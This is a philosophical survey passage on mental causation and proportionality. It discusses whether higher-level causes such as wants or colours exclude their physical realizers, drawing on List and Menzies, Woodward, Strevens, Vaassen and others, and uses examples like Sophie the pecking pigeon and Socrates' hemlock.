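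A mental state can exclude its realizer as a cause of one effect but not of another. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, imagines an intention to dial a phone number that makes a difference to both the dialling and a tremor in the hand. Suppose slightly different neural patterns would have realized the same intention and led to the dialling without the tremor. Then the intention excludes the actual pattern as a cause of the dialling, but both the intention and the pattern cause the tremor. This is awkward for List and Menzies's suggestion that realization-sensitivity might be a sign that a mental property is identical to its realizer, because the intention cannot be identical to the pattern for one effect and distinct from it for the other.

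### How common is downward exclusion?

List and Menzies think that downward exclusion is the normal case in psychology and the other sciences above physics. Part of their evidence is how people talk about causes. Lewis contrasted a point-blank shot, which would kill in almost any circumstances, with a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The disappointed rival moves to another city, marries there and has descendants, who eventually die. They would never have lived without the letter, so their deaths depend on it, but people are reluctant to say that the letter caused the deaths. Woodward attributes this reluctance to the fragility of the dependence, since many small changes would have broken the chain. List and Menzies conclude that we expect causal relations to survive modest changes in the circumstances, which in the higher-level sciences include changes of realizer.

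This supports a claim about which relations scientists look for. Whether a particular want is related to a particular movement in this way is an empirical question, as List and Menzies accept. Menzies (2015), in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, suggests a way to settle it without experiments. Suppose that to realize a mental state is to play its causal role. Then anything that realized the decision to throw a ball would, by definition, lead to the throw, and the decision would always rule out its actual realizer as a cause of the throw.

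However, this shortcut makes a different problem worse. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, argues that a property defined by its effects is unfit to be a cause of those effects, just as a pill's "power to induce sleep" is not a further cause of sleep alongside its chemistry. She defines a "letter-maker" as anything in a state that her presence at the computer typically causes and that typically makes letters appear on her screen. Her cat, standing on the *k* key, is a letter-maker. If it had not been one, no *k* would have appeared, but the pressure of its paw, not its being a letter-maker, made the *k* appear. Beebee expects some solution to Kim's problem to succeed, probably Woodward's, but thinks that her own problem would remain. Her problem does not affect red, which we can identify without mentioning pigeons, but it does affect a want if all we mean by "want" is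 whatever state leads to getting the thing wanted.

### What would have happened without the realizer?

Whether downward exclusion holds depends on what would have replaced N if N had been absent. List and Menzies say it is natural to suppose that a card that was not crimson would have been another shade of red. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (Jäger 2021) describes a case where this is false. Experimenters put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box, draw the crimson one at random and show it to Sophie, who pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. Crimson therefore meets the absence condition and is a cause in this case, even though Sophie still pecks at every shade of red.

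The compatibility result gives the same verdict, but for an odd reason. The disk isn't red in any of the closest worlds without crimson, so clause 3 has nothing to apply to and holds trivially. The relation between red and pecking therefore counts as realization-sensitive by definition, even though the shade of red makes no difference to this bird.

The same could happen with a want. Suppose an animal is only just hungry enough to want food, so that without this exact neural pattern it would not have wanted food. Then the pattern is a cause of its walk to the bowl. In a hungrier animal, which would have wanted food even without that exact pattern, the pattern is not a cause. Whether the neurons count as a cause would then depend on how easily the animal could have lacked the want. That seems to have little to do with how the want and the neurons are related to the walking.

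Weslake adds that Yablo does not explain in his original story how the target came to be crimson, so the story does not settle what colour the target would otherwise have been. He thinks we prefer "red" however we complete the story. If so, that preference cannot depend on what colour the target would otherwise have been. List and Menzies could reply that all the relevant colours count as close, including ones that were never in the box. This reply fits their first statement of their conditions, which refers to "relevantly similar" situations, and it gives the right answer for Sophie. But they would then have to explain why a situation that was never going to arise should count as relevant, which is the same problem that the platform crew's single crate raised.

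Jäger prefers to return to Yablo's idea that a cause should be both required for its effect and enough for it. On his version, x is required for y if y would not have occurred if any more general event had occurred without x. (He excludes artificial either-or events, which cause trouble for Yablo's definition too.) x is enough for y if no more specific event is required for y. Crimson is not required, even though the box contained no other shade of red, because a red disk of another shade would still have made Sophie peck.

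On this account, the exclusion principle is true. Suppose that a want and its realizer were both causes. Since the want is a cause, it is enough for the effect, so nothing more specific is required. But the realizer is more specific, so it is not required and is not a cause, which contradicts the supposition. Kim's conclusion still does not follow, because the cause can be the want rather than the realizer. Jäger rejects List and Menzies's claim that both can be causes, but keeps their claim that a mental cause can exclude a neural one. One drawback of the account is that "red" is no longer a complete cause of the peck. Sophie also has to be able to move and to be close enough to the disk, so the full cause is a long conjunction of such facts.

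Jäger's other objection concerns the size of the innermost sphere, which List and Menzies never specify. Suppose someone waves for a taxi. If the sphere contains only worlds in which he does so, both his intention to wave for a taxi and his more general intention to wave pass the presence condition. If it also includes worlds where he means to wave at a friend, the general intention fails. If it further includes worlds where he means to hail a taxi but suddenly feels weak, both fail. Jäger also shows that whenever M and N both count as causes, adding one world to the sphere in which M has a different realizer stops one of them from counting. M fails the presence condition if B is absent in that world, and N fails the absence condition if B is present.

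Ordinary usage does not seem to help us choose the size. Suppose Anna bets Beth that if she flicks a switch, the light will come on. She flicks it, and the light comes on. Beth cannot refuse to pay by pointing out that the cable is brittle and the light might easily have stayed off. This suggests that when the "if" part of a conditional is true, we look only at what actually happened, as Lewis's rule requires.

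List and Menzies give a partial answer, taken from Woodward, that the variations that matter depend on the context and sometimes on the science. Economists, for instance, sometimes require their basic causal relations to hold even when what people know changes. The objection also affects downward exclusion less than upward exclusion. A want excludes its realizer because the realizer fails the absence condition, which concerns only worlds where the realizer is missing. The actual world is never one of those worlds, so this part of the argument works equally well on Lewis's rule.

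### Sufficiency and production

Kim's own principle is stated in terms of sufficiency, so he could insist that whatever is sufficient for an effect is a cause of it. List and Menzies reply with Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes contraceptive pills and does not get pregnant. Given the laws of biology, taking them guarantees this outcome, but the pills are irrelevant because he would not have become pregnant anyway. Menzies adds that, among people with a certain virus, a rash may guarantee a later fever without causing it, because the virus causes both. Sufficiency is therefore not enough for causation. Jäger, who defends the exclusion principle for difference-makers, agrees that the sufficiency version is false if "cause" means difference-maker.

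Kim could also say that he meant production. List and Menzies complain that he does not explain this notion, which he borrows from Elizabeth Anscombe, who treats it as primitive. Kim later wrote that a continuous chain of intermediate steps connects productive causes to their effects, and that physical processes such as the transfer of energy or momentum constitute the connection. Menzies replies that if production means such a transfer by definition, Kim has assumed from the start that nothing non-physical can produce anything. If it does not, the problem of relevance returns, since a continuous chain of digestion and metabolism also leads from the man's pill to his not being pregnant.

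The pill example shows that production is not enough for causal relevance, but it is a poor model for a neural state. The man would not get pregnant even if he took neither the pill nor anything in its place, whereas an animal's legs would not move if its neurons did not fire and nothing else fired in their place. N fails the absence condition only because a similar state would have occurred in its place. Kim could therefore grant that a cause must be relevant as well as productive, and argue that N is relevant in the weaker sense that the legs would not move without N or a substitute. List and Menzies would then have to defend their absence condition on other grounds, because the pill example does not support it over this weaker sense.

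### Is the physical world still causally closed?

If the want causes the movement and its neural realizer does not, some physical events may have no physical cause. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, argue that this is too high a price for a physicalist, and that Menzies has only three ways to respond:

- He can accept that closure fails. Kim thought that this would return us to Descartes, with physics having to mention minds in order to be complete.
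- He can weaken closure, so that every physical effect need only have a *sufficient* physical condition.
- He can hold that mental causation is always realization-sensitive, so that want and realizer are both causes. But then a slight change in the neurons would prevent the movement, and it would be hard to maintain that many neural states can realize the same want in one brain.

Menzies weakens closure. He thinks that the usual argument from closure to the identity of mind and brain uses "cause" in two senses. Closure is probably true if it concerns sufficient conditions, but then it is compatible with a mental difference-maker. It conflicts with one only if it concerns difference-makers, and we have good reason to think that version false. His analogy is a light switch flipped quickly. The quick flip is sufficient for the light to come on, but a slow flip would have worked too, so the speed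 makes no difference. Only the flip counts as the cause, and nobody infers from this that something unphysical happened in the wiring.

Bermúdez and Cahen object that closure matters because it supports the completeness of physics, the idea that we never need to go outside physics to explain a physical event. They ask what explains the movement on Menzies's view. If the want does, physics is incomplete. If the neural state does, an explanation can cite something even though the event would have happened without it.

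This objection seems weaker than it looks. In Menzies's model every physical state follows by law from an earlier physical state, so the want never has to fill a gap in the physical sequence. N is also not the only physical candidate for the cause. In the monkey study that List and Menzies discuss, the reach seems to depend on an average firing rate, which is itself a neural property. That rate could make a difference to the reach even though the exact sequence of firings does not. Downward exclusion then rules out one overly detailed physical cause and leaves a coarser one. A reductionist could even say that the intention is this coarser cause.

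Closure in terms of difference-makers is seriously threatened only if the realizers of a mental state have no such physical property in common, as may be true of pain in people and octopuses. The physical candidate for the difference-maker would then be a long list of very different physical properties joined by "or". Closure survives if such a list is itself a physical property, but Menzies doubts that it is.

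One can also avoid the conflict by going back to (M*). Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, argue that if a want causes a movement, then its realizer does too. Some intervention removes the want and thereby prevents the movement. To remove the want, it must remove every state that could realize it, including the actual one. So there is a change to the actual realizer under which the movement does not occur, and by (M*) that is all the realizer needs in order to be a cause. (They assume that one operation can count as an intervention both on the want and on its realizer, which other interventionists dispute.)

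Weslake reaches a similar result from sufficiency. If N guarantees the movement whatever values the other variables take, then N must be absent in any situation without the movement. If the model contains such a situation, some change to N goes with a change in the movement, so N is a cause.

On this approach, closure holds even for causes in the full sense, and the exclusion principle is false because the want and the neural state are both causes. The want may still give the better explanation, so List and Menzies's "autonomy" survives only as a claim about explanation. This is probably the safer answer to Kim. It needs no assumption about which neural state would have replaced the actual one, and it avoids the complaint that List and Menzies's conditions exclude ordinary causes. List and Menzies could reply that it counts too many things as causes, since any overly detailed description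 of a cause will qualify.

### Program explanation

In 1990, Jackson and Pettit proposed another way to give the two levels different causal roles. Suppose water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. A particular molecule, moving fast enough, broke a particular bond in the glass. The boiling ensured that some molecule or other would strike hard enough, but it did not itself strike the glass in addition to the molecule. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling *programs* for the cracking. A computer program similarly ensures that the machine will do certain things, while the electronics carry them out. In the same way, a want for food would ensure that the animal is in one of the neural states that set its legs moving.

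Jackson and Pettit's account has a lot in common with List and Menzies's realization-insensitivity. On both, the higher-level property matters because the effect would have followed from its other likely realizers too. But for List and Menzies, the want is the cause and the exact neural state is not. For Jackson and Pettit, the want is causally *relevant*, but only the lower-level property is causally *efficacious*. Their view keeps the physical world causally closed and gives Kim most of what he asked for, since only lower-level properties produce effects.

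It also raises Block's worry that causal powers drain away, since neural states have realizers too and would then only program for the movement. Kim might add that a want that does not help produce the movement is epiphenomenal, however useful it is in explanations. Beebee thinks this would be less alarming than it sounds. Even if mental properties are not causally relevant in her sense, particular mental events can still be causes, and knowing what an animal wants can still help us explain and predict what it does.

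## Does proportionality reject ordinary causes or recommend absurd ones?

A want can exclude its neural realizer as a cause only if causes *must* be proportional to their effects. That strict requirement also excludes causes that nobody doubts. In Bontly's (2005) example, Socrates drank hemlock and died, but any other poison would have killed him too. "He drank poison" therefore screens off "he drank hemlock", just as red screens off scarlet. If only proportional causal claims are true, it is false that drinking hemlock killed Socrates.

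Yablo noticed the same difficulty in 1992. If Lucy drops a rock on a sandcastle, any object with enough momentum would have flattened it, so the proportional cause leaves out both Lucy and the rock. Carolina Sartorio objects that a theory that removes particular people from causes also breaks the link between causation and moral responsibility, as Rubenstein reports in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*.

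The problem is most serious for Strevens and for List and Menzies, who treat disproportionate claims as false. It is milder for those who think proportional claims merely explain more, but they still face it, because "hemlock" doesn't seem even a slightly worse answer than "poison", and many people would probably prefer it.

### More ordinary causes that fail

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober gave a mathematical counterexample in 2012. Suppose that Y depends on X in such a way that X = 3 and X = 22 both produce Y = 6, and no other value of X does. One such function is

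Y = (X − 3)(X − 22) + 6

Suppose Y is 6 whenever X is 3 or 22. If X is set to 3, it would be absurd to deny that this caused Y to be 6. Yet X = 3 is too specific by the proportionality requirement, because "X is 3 or 22" is also sufficient and is more general. Similarly, a house plant may wilt from too little water or too much, but nobody would say that a parched plant wilted because it was either parched or waterlogged. These examples also count against the parsimony clause in Woodward's (P), which favours causes whose every change goes with a change in the effect. Many good scientific laws allow different values of the cause to produce the same effect.

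Neil McDonnell added a standard case of pre-emption in 2017. Suzy picks up the only rock and throws it, breaking a window. If she had not, Billy would have thrown it, and he never misses. Suzy's throw fails List and Menzies's absence condition, because the window would have broken anyway. "A child threw the rock" passes both of their conditions, so their theory implies that a child's throw broke the window and that Suzy's did not.

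Lewis dealt with such cases by dividing the causal chain. The rock's position halfway to the window depends on Suzy's throw, and by the time the rock is there, the breaking depends on its position, because Billy no longer has a rock to throw. Lewis inferred that the throw caused the breaking. List and Menzies can't use this solution, because it assumes that causation is transitive. Each event in the chain is proportional to the next, but the throw is not proportional to the breaking.

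Strevens's definition may do better here. Suzy's *touching* the rock is more general than her throwing it, and the window would have broken even if she had only touched it, but touching it is not causally sufficient for the breaking. His definition does have trouble with J. L. Mackie's example of a sledgehammer flattening a chestnut. "Some half of the sledgehammer hit the chestnut" is more general than "the sledgehammer hit the chestnut" and still sufficient, since half the sledgehammer would have been enough. On Strevens's definition, the impact of the whole hammer was therefore too specific to be the cause.

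### Keeping half of the principle

All these causes fail proportionality because they contain more than the effect required, not too little. Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, therefore keeps Yablo's condition that a cause be *enough* for its effect and drops the condition that it be *required*. On this view, a cause must screen off every more specific version of itself, but a more general version may screen it off. Drinking hemlock passes, since Socrates would still have died if he had sipped it rather than guzzled it. X = 3, Suzy's throw and the sledgehammer's impact also pass.

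Vaassen defends the claim that we tolerate causes that are too specific but not causes that are too general. The example is a man called Dougie, who wears a hat every weekday but wears boots only on Fridays. One Friday he checks the calendar and puts on both. It seems true both that he put on the hat because the calendar showed it was Friday and that he put it on because the calendar showed it was a weekday. But it seems false that he put on the boots because the calendar showed it was a weekday, since he would have worn shoes on a Tuesday.

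This is because we want causal knowledge that carries over to new situations. Scarlet cards make Sophie peck in many different circumstances, whereas coloured cards make her peck only when the colour is red.

One might object that "Suzy's throw broke the window" is true, although the window would not have broken if she had thrown a sponge. Vaassen replies that "Suzy's throw" refers to her throwing a rock, and that the sentence sounds false if we insist that it covers any throwing motion. Defenders of the full principle cannot give a similar reply by claiming that "hemlock" loosely means "poison". "Drinking hemlock killed Socrates" still sounds true even if we first spell out that he drank hemlock and not cyanide or anything else.

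Vaassen's half of the principle gives a weaker answer to Kim than the full principle does. A physical state that guarantees Sophie's peck one second in advance has to include everything within 300,000 km of her, because anything nearer could interfere in time. The full principle excludes this state as a cause because nearly all of its detail is irrelevant. Vaassen's half allows it to be a cause, so he has to reject the exclusion principle and accept that causes at different levels can share an effect. But he does not think that a higher-level property automatically inherits the causal status of its realizer. A desire for water causes someone to reach for a glass only if they would still have reached for it when the same desire had a different neural or chemical basis, which experimenters can in principle test.

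### Were the variables badly chosen?

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends the full principle by putting two constraints on variables. The values of a variable must cover every possibility that is relevant in the context, and no two of them may hold at once. If someone tells us that Socrates drank hemlock and died, and mentions no other poison or way of taking it, we assume by Grice's maxims that they have left out nothing important, and that the alternative was for him not to drink hemlock. Compared with that alternative, drinking it is perfectly proportional to his death.

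Someone might object that Socrates could have eaten hemlock leaves instead. McDonald replies that Socrates could have done both, so eating and drinking belong to separate variables. If we hold eating fixed at *does not eat hemlock* and vary drinking, his death depends on whether he drinks.

This reply could also help with pre-emption. Woodward holds Billy's inaction fixed when he asks what effect Suzy's throw had. McDonnell objects that defenders of strict proportionality cannot consistently do the same, since they let crimson replace scarlet when they ask what Sophie would have done if the card had not been scarlet. McDonald's second constraint explains why the cases differ, because a card cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over, while Suzy and Billy can both throw.

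McDonald considers a jailer who can afford hemlock leaves or hemlock milk, but not both. Eating and drinking hemlock then exclude each other, so they become values of one variable, and she accepts that *consuming* hemlock, not drinking it, is the cause of Socrates' death. Suzy and Billy can both throw if they have a rock each, but if they have only one between them, the same reasoning implies that Suzy's throw is not the cause of the breaking. McDonald's conclusion about the jailer's case is also hard to accept, because a coroner who knew about the jailer's budget would still record that Socrates died from drinking hemlock.

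### Woodward's revised condition

Woodward has less to explain, because for him proportionality is a matter of degree and only ranks causes, so hemlock can still be a cause of death. But Shapiro and Sober's example did persuade him to replace (P). The new condition, (P*), applies to competing causal claims about the same effect that all satisfy (M*):

Other things being equal, we should prefer the claims that more fully represent how the effect depends on its causes.

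A claim can fall short of (P*) by implying a dependence that does not exist or by omitting one that does. Shapiro and Sober's function does neither, so it satisfies (P*) even though two values of X give the same value of Y.

The new condition also deals with an example from Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*. She describes Sophie's card with a variable that has only two values, *scarlet* and *cyan*. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so every change in this variable goes with a change in her behaviour, and the variable satisfies (P) as well as RED does. A similar variable can be built for any effect that has a cause, by pairing the exact state of the cause with another exact state that would not have produced the effect. (P) therefore gives no reason to prefer a higher level of description to a lower one. (P*) counts against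 the scarlet-or-cyan variable because it omits what Sophie would do if the card were crimson or green. McDonald's first constraint excludes the variable for the same reason, but she accepts it if the cards come from a factory that makes only those two colours.

### The disjunction problem

However, if a better cause is one that covers more possibilities, red is no longer the best. Franklin-Hall supposes that Sophie would also peck if someone offered her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. A variable with the values *red card or food or tickling or brain stimulation* and *none of these* matches her pecking perfectly and covers cases that RED does not, but it is clearly a worse explanation of why she pecked just now. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the requirement seems to favour long lists of possible causes joined by "or".

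The problem extends beyond the pigeon example, since almost any effect could come about in several ways. An ecologist might explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in fox numbers. A flood, an outbreak of rabbit influenza, hunters or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens would also have reduced the population. No ecologist would explain the shortage by saying that at least one of these things happened. Franklin-Hall says that such explanations suffer from "a kind of explanatory hypoxia", because they are so abstract that they tell us too little about what actually happened.

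Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could correct this. A causal relation is more stable the fewer background conditions it needs. Red cards make Sophie peck only if there is light and her optic nerves are intact, while the smell of food might need moving air. The long "or" variable needs every condition its parts need, so it is less stable than RED, and we could try to balance stability against coverage. But Franklin-Hall can add the conditions to the variable itself: *a red card with light and intact nerves, or food with moving air, or* and so on. The new variable depends on no background conditions, so it is as stable as a law of physics, and it covers every case and matches the pecking exactly. It amounts to "one of the circumstances in which Sophie pecks", which explains almost nothing.

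A simple case helps test the proposed solutions. Rubenstein imagines a pigeon trained to peck at red things and also at yellow things. We can add that it ignores orange. Someone shows it a red card and it pecks. "The card was red or yellow" is more general than "the card was red" and still sufficient for the peck. Rubenstein thinks the extra generality is spurious and that "red" is still the better answer.

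### Keeping separate factors separate

Woodward's solution is to distinguish *variables* from their *values*. If two factors can be changed independently, they should be separate variables. An experimenter can change the colour of Sophie's card without tickling her, and tickle her without changing the card, so RED and TICKLE are two variables, each with its own arrow to PECK. This model contains information that the lumped variable leaves out. For example, it shows that if Sophie is blindfolded, the card's colour no longer affects her pecking but tickling still does. By (P*), the separate variables are therefore better. Scientists who build statistical models also normally enter distinct influences as separate variables.

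Franklin-Hall anticipated a version of this reply. She objects that we could equally well use a network in which the scarlet-or-cyan variable represents the actual cause and other variables cover the remaining possibilities, so the reply gives no reason to prefer red to scarlet. Woodward's rule seems to block that network, since we cannot set the colours of one card independently and so should not spread them over several variables. But the rule does not block a single variable with a value for every shade, which Woodward accepts.

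The rule does not settle the case of the pigeon trained on red and yellow, because a card cannot be red and yellow all over. Woodward can represent the card's colour with the values *red or yellow* and *neither*. He can also use *red*, *yellow* and *neither*, and add that the bird pecks at the first two. Both variables fully represent how the pecking depends on colour, so (P*) permits both. (P*) rules out only the variable with the values *red* and *not red*, which wrongly implies that a yellow card would have prevented the peck.

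In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) tries to show that interventionists also have a reason to prefer "red" to the long list when explaining a single event. For an interventionist, the point of explaining Sophie's peck is to identify changes that would have prevented it. RED does this better than the scarlet-or-cyan variable, because changing the colour to cyan is also changing it to a colour that isn't red. The explanation in terms of RED therefore covers the change identified by the narrower one, and others as well.

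The long list does not include everything in the explanation in terms of RED. "She pecked because the card was red" implies that someone could have prevented the peck by changing the card's colour and doing nothing else. "She pecked because the card was red or someone fed or tickled her" does not imply this. For all it tells us, she pecked because of a tickle, and a blue card would have made no difference. Blanchard draws two principles from the comparison:

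- *Exhaustivity*: an explanation is better if it also covers alternatives to the cases already covered, as crimson is an alternative to scarlet. It gets no credit for covering distinct circumstances, such as tickling, that could occur at the same time.
- *Specificity*: if an explanation lumps together several factors, and changing only one of them would have changed the effect, an explanation that cites that factor alone is better.

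Exhaustivity favours red over scarlet but does not decide between red and the long list. Specificity then favours red over the list, since nobody was tickling or feeding Sophie, and starting to do so would not have stopped her. Specificity does not favour scarlet over red, because whichever shade of red the card had, changing it to a colour that isn't red would have stopped her.

For the pigeon trained on red and yellow, Blanchard's principles seem to favour "red or yellow" as the cause. Yellow is an alternative to red, so a cause that covers it does better on Exhaustivity, and painting the card blue would have stopped the pecking whether the card was red or yellow. This conflicts with Rubenstein's intuition, but it isn't absurd in the way the long list is, because someone who wanted to stop the pecking would need to know that switching to a yellow card wouldn't work.

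Rubenstein's more serious objection to Specificity is that we can rewrite even an ordinary cause as a list of alternatives. Suppose it is raining in Cambridge when Sophie pecks. "The card is red" is equivalent to "either the card is red and it is raining in Cambridge, or the card is red and it is not raining in Cambridge". Only the first part is true, and making it false by changing the card would have stopped the pecking. The second part is already false, and making it true would not have stopped the pecking. By Specificity, "the card was red" is therefore too vague, and a better explanation would mention the weather in Cambridge. Blanchard needs some way to exclude variables that mix colours with weather, and it is hard to see how the idea of an intervention could provide one by itself.

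### Natural properties

Yablo's trade-off between proportionality and naturalness would count against the long list, since *being red or near someone who is tickling a pigeon* is not a natural property. Vaassen also relies on naturalness, and mentions Lewis's measure of it, by which a property is more natural the shorter its definition in the vocabulary of fundamental physics. The definition of "the calendar says it's Friday" would be very long, but the definition of "the calendar says it's Friday, or a burglar is forcing Dougie to wear a hat at gunpoint" would be longer.

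Many interventionists distrust this solution because they want a theory of causation without heavy metaphysical commitments. Franklin-Hall worries that in practice we would find out which properties are natural by checking which ones scientists use, so the philosopher's theory would add little to a report of what scientists do. Rubenstein thinks naturalness is no more mysterious than the laws and counterfactuals that theories of causation already rely on, but he doubts that it always gives the right answers. For instance, "poison" is not obviously less natural than "hemlock".

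The pigeon trained on red and yellow shows a deeper problem with appealing to naturalness. At first, naturalness gives the answer Rubenstein wants, because "red" seems more natural than "red or yellow". But suppose physicists discover that all and only red or yellow objects reflect a special kind of photon, and that the pigeon's eye can detect a photon's frequency but not its kind. "Red or yellow" would then turn out to be a fairly natural property, but nothing would have changed in how the bird sees or what makes it peck. If "red or yellow" was a poor cause before the discovery, it should still be one afterwards.

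### Cohesion

Rubenstein concludes that the trouble with disjunctive causes is their lack of *cohesion*. Roughly, the cases they group together do not form a single region of similar cases. Colours, for example, can be arranged by similarity, with orange between red and yellow. Red occupies one connected region of this space, since one can move gradually from any shade of red to any other without leaving red, whereas "red or green" occupies two separate regions. "The card is red or someone is tickling Sophie" is not a region of any such space, because tickling is not a colour.

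We can add this requirement to Strevens's definition. A proportional cause is then the most general *cohesive* condition that is sufficient for the effect. For Sophie this is red, because "scarlet" can be extended to the rest of red without a gap, and the long list is not cohesive. For the pigeon that pecks at red and yellow but not at orange, the colours that make it peck form two separate regions, so red is the proportional cause here too, whatever physicists discover about photons. If the pigeon also pecked at orange, the whole band from red to yellow would be connected and "red" would be too specific, which seems right. Cohesion also solves Shapiro and Sober's problem, because 3 and 22 are isolated points on the number line, so X = 3 cannot be extended to include 22 without a gap.

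Requiring cohesion helps less with the Socrates case. If poisons form a connected region in some suitable space, drinking hemlock is still too specific to be the proportional cause of his death. Connectedness is also a crude test, since two large regions joined by a narrow bridge would pass it. Rubenstein suggests that cohesion may come in degrees, and he doesn't expect a definite answer in every case. Sartorio has argued that some real causes are disjunctive. If she is right, we should weigh cohesion against proportionality instead of always requiring it.

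Rubenstein points out that scientists already rely on similarity, which may ease the worry that it is as mysterious as naturalness. When a neuroscientist measures how strongly a neuron responds to a dozen colours and draws a smooth curve through the results, she assumes that some colours are more alike than others. Without that assumption, infinitely many curves would fit the data equally well.

Whether a cause is cohesive depends on which similarities count. Strevens applies cohesion to the physical *process* from cause to effect, and takes the relevant similarities from fundamental physics. Brian Weatherson objects that good explanations in psychology and economics often group together processes that are physically very different. If physical similarity were the standard, pain in people and octopuses might look as disjunctive as "red or tickled". Rubenstein prefers similarities drawn from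 higher-level laws, such as those about how colours affect visual systems. By that standard, a want could be cohesive despite having many different neural realizers, provided they all play a similar part in the laws of psychology.

### Extra conditions that ride along

Proportionality can also allow irrelevant conditions to be added to a cause. Suppose someone proposes that Sophie pecked because the card was red *and black holes exist*. Black holes exist in every situation we would ordinarily consider relevant, so in those situations the combined condition holds exactly when the card is red. It therefore meets both of List and Menzies's conditions and matches the pecking perfectly, as (P) requires. Rubenstein calls this piggybacking.

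Yablo's definition can rule out the combination of the card being red and black holes existing, provided the definition lets us compare that combination with "the card was red" alone. If the card had been red and there had been no black holes, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off the combination. Woodward's rule about separate variables also rules it out. The colour of a card and the existence of black holes could vary independently, so they should be two variables, and the second makes no difference to the pecking.

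Verónica Gómez Sánchez describes a harder case. A coin hits the floor and makes a certain sound because of its size and shape. The sound also depends counterfactually on the coin's monetary value, because if the coin had been worth a different amount, it would have been a different size and sounded different. Yablo's definition doesn't settle whether the value is also a cause, because size and shape are not a more specific version of value. A disc of exactly the same size and shape could have been worth something else.

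Strevens can answer that the sound follows by causal laws from the coin's size and shape, but not from its value. An interventionist can answer that the example uses the wrong counterfactual. To intervene on the coin's value, we must change it without changing its size. A government could do that by decreeing that such coins are worth twice as much, and the coin would sound the same when it fell. The value is therefore not a cause of the sound by (M*). Theories that rely on Lewis's counterfactuals have no such easy answer.

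Extra conditions that *are* relevant raise a different problem for the half of the principle that Vaassen keeps. Sophie would not peck at a red card if she were blindfolded. So "the card was red" does not screen off "the card was red and she wasn't blindfolded", and the card's being red seems not to be enough for the peck. Likewise, Dougie's calendar would not have led him to put on a hat if he had no hat at home. Vaassen replies that such combinations are too unnatural to count as competing causes. Jäger again accepts the long conjunction as the whole cause and says that context determines which part we mention.

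But the same thing can happen within the description of the card itself. In some physically possible but extremely unlikely ways of being a red card, the card ejects a particle with enough momentum to kill the pigeon. "A *normal* red card" is therefore a more reliable cause of pecking than "a red card". We can treat normality as a background condition or declare the lethal cards irrelevant, but either way the definition again depends on a prior judgement about which situations matter.

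### Which definitions survive?

Yablo's two conditions and List and Menzies's two fail as strict requirements on causes because they exclude hemlock and Suzy's throw. McDonald's attempt to save strict proportionality fails when the alternatives exclude each other. Strevens's definition, with cohesion added, works well for picking out the best cause of a particular event, but as a test of whether something is a cause at all, it still has trouble with the sledgehammer and probably with hemlock.

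Vaassen's half of the principle is more plausible as a strict requirement, because it allows all the ordinary causes and still excludes those that are too general. It must be supplemented by naturalness, or preferably cohesion, to exclude artificial combinations. (P*), together with (M*) and the rule about separate variables, is also defensible, because it only ranks causes and never excludes one for being too specific.

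Cohesion and (P*) give different results for the pigeon trained on red and yellow, probably because they suit different questions. "Red" is a good answer if someone asks what made the bird peck this time, but "red or yellow" is better if they want to know how to stop it pecking.

None of the surviving positions supports downward exclusion. If hemlock can be a cause of death even though any poison would have worked, a neural state can be a cause of a movement even though other realizers of the same want would have worked. (P*) also doesn't make the higher-level description better than a complete lower-level one.

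## If the whole mechanism is known, does the higher-level explanation still add anything?

Suppose a neuroscientist knows exactly how Sophie's nervous system works and can name every neuron that fired between the sight of the scarlet card and the peck. Sophie's trainer knows only that she pecks at red things. Does the trainer's explanation, that the card was red, add anything to the neuroscientist's? Some philosophers think the trainer's explanation is better because it leaves out irrelevant detail. Others think it is at best a convenience for people who don't know the details. Woodward thinks it is no worse, as long as the peck doesn't depend on the details it leaves out.

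### The case for the higher level

According to the *Introduction* to the volume *Levels of Explanation*, philosophers of explanation have gradually come to agree that the best explanations need not come from fundamental physics. Hilary Putnam gave an influential example. A square peg just under an inch across goes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch in diameter, because the peg and the board are rigid and the peg measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner. In principle, someone could also deduce this from the position of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam denied that such a deduction has to be an explanation (Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* quotes him and partly disputes his view). Any other rigid peg and board with the same shapes would behave the same way, and a list of particle positions doesn't show this.

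Strevens's method, which makes a cause less specific for as long as it still guarantees the effect, would take us from the list to the shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses the example of a breaking window. Most of the physical details drop out because they affect only *how* the glass breaks, so the better explanation is what remains of the physical one. In *Depth*, Strevens treats understanding as knowing correct explanations, which suggests that someone who knew all the physics but had not removed these details would not yet fully understand why the window broke.

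However, Strevens's requirement of cohesion limits how far this helps the higher-level sciences. Ecologists use the same equations for lions hunting zebras and for spiders catching flies, which are very different physical processes. Strevens has to say that the equations alone are not a deep explanation, and that ecologists take for granted some further account of each pair of species. Angela Potochnik objects that ecologists seem satisfied without one.

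Weslake's *Explanatory Depth* (2010) gives a different argument for the higher level. Suppose a mole of gas expands into a larger chamber at constant temperature. One explanation of its new pressure gives the initial position and momentum of every molecule and traces each collision. Another uses the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure and volume to the amount of gas and its temperature. The laws of molecular motion are more general than the gas law, but the first explanation also includes the molecules' initial conditions, so it applies only to a gas with exactly those conditions. The second applies to that gas and countless others. Weslake calls this kind of generality abstraction and thinks it makes an explanation deeper in one respect.

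A critic can try to make the molecular explanation equally general by replacing the exact arrangement of molecules with a list of all the alternative arrangements compatible with the gas's initial state. Weslake replies that the gas law would also hold in a world where molecules obeyed Newton's mechanics instead of quantum mechanics, and the list does not cover such a world. He concedes that a higher-level explanation that does not extend to physically impossible cases like this is only as good as the corresponding list.

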